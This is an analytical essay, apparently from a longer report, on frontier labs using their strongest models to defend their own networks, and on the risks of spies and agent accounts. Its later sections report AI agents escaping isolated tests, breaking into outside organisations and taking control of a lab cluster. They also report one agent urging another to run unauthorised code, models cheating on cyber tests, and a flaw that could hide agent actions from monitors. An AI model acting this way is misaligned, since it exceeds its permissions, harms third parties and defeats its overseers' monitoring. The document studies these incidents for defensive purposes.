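Early access to the strongest model may matter less for removing intruders than for finding zero-days. Hugging Face read its logs with an open-weight model, so a lab can start reading its own without waiting for its newest model.

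### What no model can see

Mandiant often couldn't tell how the BRICKSTORM group had got in, because the victims had already deleted the logs from that time. The group's average stay was 393 days. If a lab keeps its logs for 180 days and finds an intruder after 393, the records of the first 213 days are gone, including the entry and perhaps the theft. A stronger model can't recover them. Keeping logs for longer helps only from then on, so a lab that extends its 180-day limit today will need another 213 days before its records cover an average BRICKSTORM stay.

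Other intrusions leave hardly any records. TelecomTV's *Telcos targeted by threat actor ‘sleeper cells’* reports that the security company Rapid7 found a backdoor called BPFdoor in telecom networks and linked it to a Chinese group. BPFdoor sits in the core of the operating system and does nothing until it receives a specially made message, so it makes no regular contact with its owner that a model could spot. Rapid7 has released a free scanner that can find the backdoor, but many appliances don't allow defenders to run it.

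A search that finds nothing also can't prove that nobody is there. How reassuring it is depends on two things: the share of possible hiding places that leave records, and the chance that the model recognises an intruder in those records. Multiplying them gives the chance that the search finds an intruder who is present. The rest follows from Bayes' rule:

chance that an intruder remains = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

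Here p is the chance that the lab had an intruder before the search, and d is the chance that the search would have found an intruder if there was one. The table uses invented numbers, with p set at 20 percent, and assumes no false alarms.

| Search | Hiding places that leave records | Model recognises the intruder | Search finds the intruder (d) | Chance one remains after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
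| Weaker model, poor records | 40% | 50% | 20% | 17% |
| Perfect model, poor records | 40% | 100% | 40% | 13% |
| Weaker model, good records | 80% | 50% | 40% | 13% |
| Perfect model, good records | 80% | 100% | 80% | 5% |

With poor records, even a perfect model only reduces the chance from 20 percent to 13 percent. Doubling the share of hiding places that leave records helps as much as making the weaker model perfect, and a lab can improve its records without a new model.

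Some measures work against intruders nobody has found. Google says appliances should rarely contact the internet from their management addresses, except to fetch updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer. If a lab blocks all other internet traffic from those addresses, a backdoor that relies on it to contact its owner stops working. Replacing keys on a schedule would have made the Greek organisation's 2022 directory useless. Scheduled replacement does less against an intruder who is still inside and can capture each new key, so a lab also has to rebuild machines regularly.

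### When the intruder can use the lab's own model

Spies are interested in AI research, but evidence that they have stayed inside a lab for long is harder to find. An Infosecurity Magazine article reports that in 2026 Google saw attempted attacks on AI research both at labs and at organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare. It also describes a China-aligned group that has tried since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. The article doesn't name any lab where an intruder stayed for months.

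That is weak reassurance, since Google doesn't name the technology companies in the BRICKSTORM campaign. Also, an intruder who entered a lab after early November 2025 and stayed undetected for 393 days would not have been found by the end of November 2026.

How much such an intruder would gain depends on what they can reach.

| What the intruder can reach | What the intruder gains | What the lab can undo |
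|---|---|---|
| Email and chat | Security plans, shared passwords, early warning of an eviction | It can replace the passwords and change the plans |
| Code and the list of unrepaired flaws | The strong model's findings, without needing the model | It can repair the flaws |
| An internal model, through a staff account | The lab's newest hacking ability, perhaps without safeguards | It can close the account |
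| Model weights | Permanent use of the model outside the lab's control | Nothing |

The second row describes a side effect of the head start. When a lab searches its own systems with its strongest model, it produces a list of ways to break into them. Until the lab finishes the repairs, a spy who can read the list doesn't need an equally strong model to find those weaknesses. The lab should keep the list on a separate system that few people can use.

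In the third row, the gap between the lab and the attacker disappears. In the middle estimate, the internal lead and the lag of open-weight models add up to seven months, but an intruder with a working staff account would not have to wait. Using the model would be risky, because a lab can record every request and look for employees who suddenly ask for exploits. A careful spy might therefore read the plans without using the model.

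A lab therefore does best to use its previous model to look for intruders before the new one exists. It could also put the new model on freshly built machines, with new accounts and keys, so that an intruder elsewhere in the network would have to break in again to reach it.

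## Does holding the strongest models also make a lab more difficult to defend?

Holding the strongest models does make a lab harder to defend. The strongest model is what a state attacker would most like to steal, and a lab that runs it throughout the company gives intruders more accounts and permissions to abuse. In summer 2026, labs' own models also broke out of test systems, and the pauses that followed limited how the labs could use those models.

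### The months when a theft pays most

A stolen model gives a state a hacking advantage only until the state could get an equal model elsewhere, which in the middle estimate is about seven months after the lab first has the model. A thief who copied the weights on the first day would have the advantage for all seven months, while one who copied them five months later would have it for two. The weights are therefore most useful to a thief when the lab has only just begun using the model to repair its systems, and a theft at that point would also end the lab's head start.

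A lab can protect a model fairly well if nobody is using it. OpenAI (2026) said that after the July attack on Hugging Face, it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. But to use a model to look for flaws, a lab has to load the weights onto working machines and let people or programs send it requests, and it then has to defend those machines and that access.

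OpenAI also said that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, so it wasn't Astra, and the attack doesn't show how early OpenAI had Astra. The firmest figure is still at least 27 days before the rollout, and the three-month internal lead in the favourable estimate looks more doubtful. The prototype does show that a lab can have strong models that customers never get, and spies would gain from stealing those too.

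### Thousands of agents with staff permissions

In September 2026, Anthropic said about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform. An agent that writes and tests code needs some of the access an engineer has. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. An intruder who controlled an agent could try to hide a harmful change among the others waiting for review.

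A friendly break-in at OpenAI shows how much access an attacker can gain through one agent account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, researchers from the start-up Hacktron AI, working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, began at the company's public discussion forum on 25 July and got into employees' accounts for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. From there they reached OpenAI's private code, proposed a harmless change as proof, and stopped. They reported the flaws, which OpenAI reportedly fixed within 14 hours. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, citing the Wall Street Journal, mentions only one employee's account, but that was enough to reach the code.

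An intruder might have reached some of the same systems through an ordinary staff login. An agent account is more dangerous when its owner has already connected it to the code, email and chat, because an intruder gets access to all of them at once.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write one part of the attack, which Opus 4.8 had failed to do, and did the rest by hand. They had an authorised version of Opus 5 with looser cyber restrictions. OpenAI had early access to its own models but hadn't closed this route before outsiders found it with a rival's model.

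Large numbers of agents also make an intruder harder to detect. Someone running three agents among 30,000 would add 0.01 percent to the total. If monitoring software wrongly flagged one agent in a hundred each day, staff would have 300 false alarms to check, which would take 150 hours a day at half an hour each. OpenAI sets a similar time limit for top-priority alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which says staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

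OpenAI built this monitoring to catch misbehaving models, but it also looks for unauthorised access and data theft, so it might catch a spy working through an agent. It uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checks, so a lab with a fixed computing budget could do about 17 percent less work. The monitoring also relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down, which isn't always an accurate guide to the model's goals (Fortune, 2026).

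Agents may also follow instructions from the wrong source. During the July attack, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. No outsider was involved, but an intruder who could leave messages where agents read them might be able to steer the agents without taking over an account.

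### When labs' own models got out

OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards to learn what its models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around the controls.

The warning signs began long before the attack, when an agent in a training run reached the internet without permission on 26 May. One internal team noticed activity of this kind in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. Staff cleaned up the affected service and restarted the tests, and the agents soon got out again. They broke into Hugging Face, and by 19 July they also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert that day, 54 days after the first unauthorised connection, led staff to the rest of the agents' activity. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals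 could have triggered an earlier response.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months. Meta has also disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

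These cases are strong evidence that the labs isolated their test systems too weakly for the models inside them, and that the labs were slow to notice. They also matter for defence, because a lab that tells a model to attack the lab's own network is running the same kind of test. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of its cyber test runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. The institute counts any out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to complete the task as cheating.

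Tasks that may be impossible seem to make this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the July attack. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. A lab that has fixed most of its flaws may be giving a model a similar task when it asks for one more.

### How a state theft would differ

The July agents began with code running on OpenAI's own machines. A state attacker would first have to get code running there, and wouldn't normally have a lab's newest model with its safeguards reduced. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about a lab's outer defences, and better evidence about what an intruder could do after getting in, for example through an account like the one Hacktron reached.

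The agents' aim was also different from a spy's, since they were after test answers. OpenAI says the events didn't affect customer data or its products. Control of a research cluster is serious, but a spy who wanted the model weights would still have to find them and get several terabytes out unnoticed.

A spy might be quieter, though, than the agents, which made so much traffic in early July that they crashed a shared internal service. Even after the crash, OpenAI took two more weeks to understand what was happening. Agents can also expose data with no spy involved. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

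### What a pause takes away from defenders

A pause in training delays the next model, while a pause in use takes away the current one. OpenAI did both in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI paused | How long | Effect on defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the attack | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | A limited way to run code returned "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | Not public |
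| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The training pause didn't itself stop the use of finished models, but all cyber work had to meet the strictest security rules |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Agents kept searching OpenAI's research environments for flaws, or resumed before training did |

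The September pause came closest to taking the strongest models away from the defenders. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access because of a mistake in OpenAI's network settings. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. Without tools, a model can still read code it is given, but it can't run the code, test a repair or search a network.

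The statement Rediff quotes contains no exemption for defensive work. It made further red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) a condition for ending the pause. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a later post in which OpenAI says that teams of agents running on its most cyber-capable models did this red-teaming in the research environments. So OpenAI used its strongest models for at least one kind of defence before training resumed on 1 October. The post does not specify whether security staff could also use them on product code or the office network.

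OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If a pause of that length had stopped all defensive use, it would have cut the middle estimate of usable time from 4 months to about 3.6. In the unfavourable case, it would have taken up nearly half of the lab's roughly 23 days.

A supporter of pauses could reply that they often delay a model's release as well. If a pause delays both the defenders and the release by 11 days, the lab gains as much internal lead as it loses, and the formula gives the same result as before. This only works if attackers also have to wait for the release. Companies that copy a model's answers have to wait, but a company that trains its model by having it practise hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, can continue during the pause.

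### Are the gains worth the costs?

The best evidence for the gains comes from OpenAI's work during the September pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had limited internet access. They also found previously unknown flaws in open-source software that OpenAI uses, and some agents escaped their isolation and reached the live internet. OpenAI said the agents found no route that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which is a weaker claim than saying they couldn't get out.

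One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on systems that use it. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them, so other Brotli users could get the fix too.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that tools built around its cyber models had "secured us far beyond what we could have unassisted". He gave no figures, and OpenAI hasn't shown what its staff would have found without the models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI now sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. This saves a lot of work, but staff might never notice an intruder who could fool the model.

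In a 2026 pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI has responded to complaints about slowing down by saying that security has to stay ahead of what its models can do, and that "the point is not to stop progress". Anthropic was less willing to pause at first. In mid-August, it said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, it had disclosed its own pauses in cyber tests and some higher-risk training.

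Another drawback of early use is that models in development may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes. A lab that puts a model to work on defence earlier gains a longer lead over attackers but knows less about how the model will behave.

A lab could get many of the security benefits of a new model and avoid some of the risks by giving it to its security team first. A small number of closely watched agents can search code, while much of the added exposure comes from thousands of agents doing everyday work. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a very short version of this. A longer version would delay the research that labs most want their models for, and thieves would still want the weights just as much.
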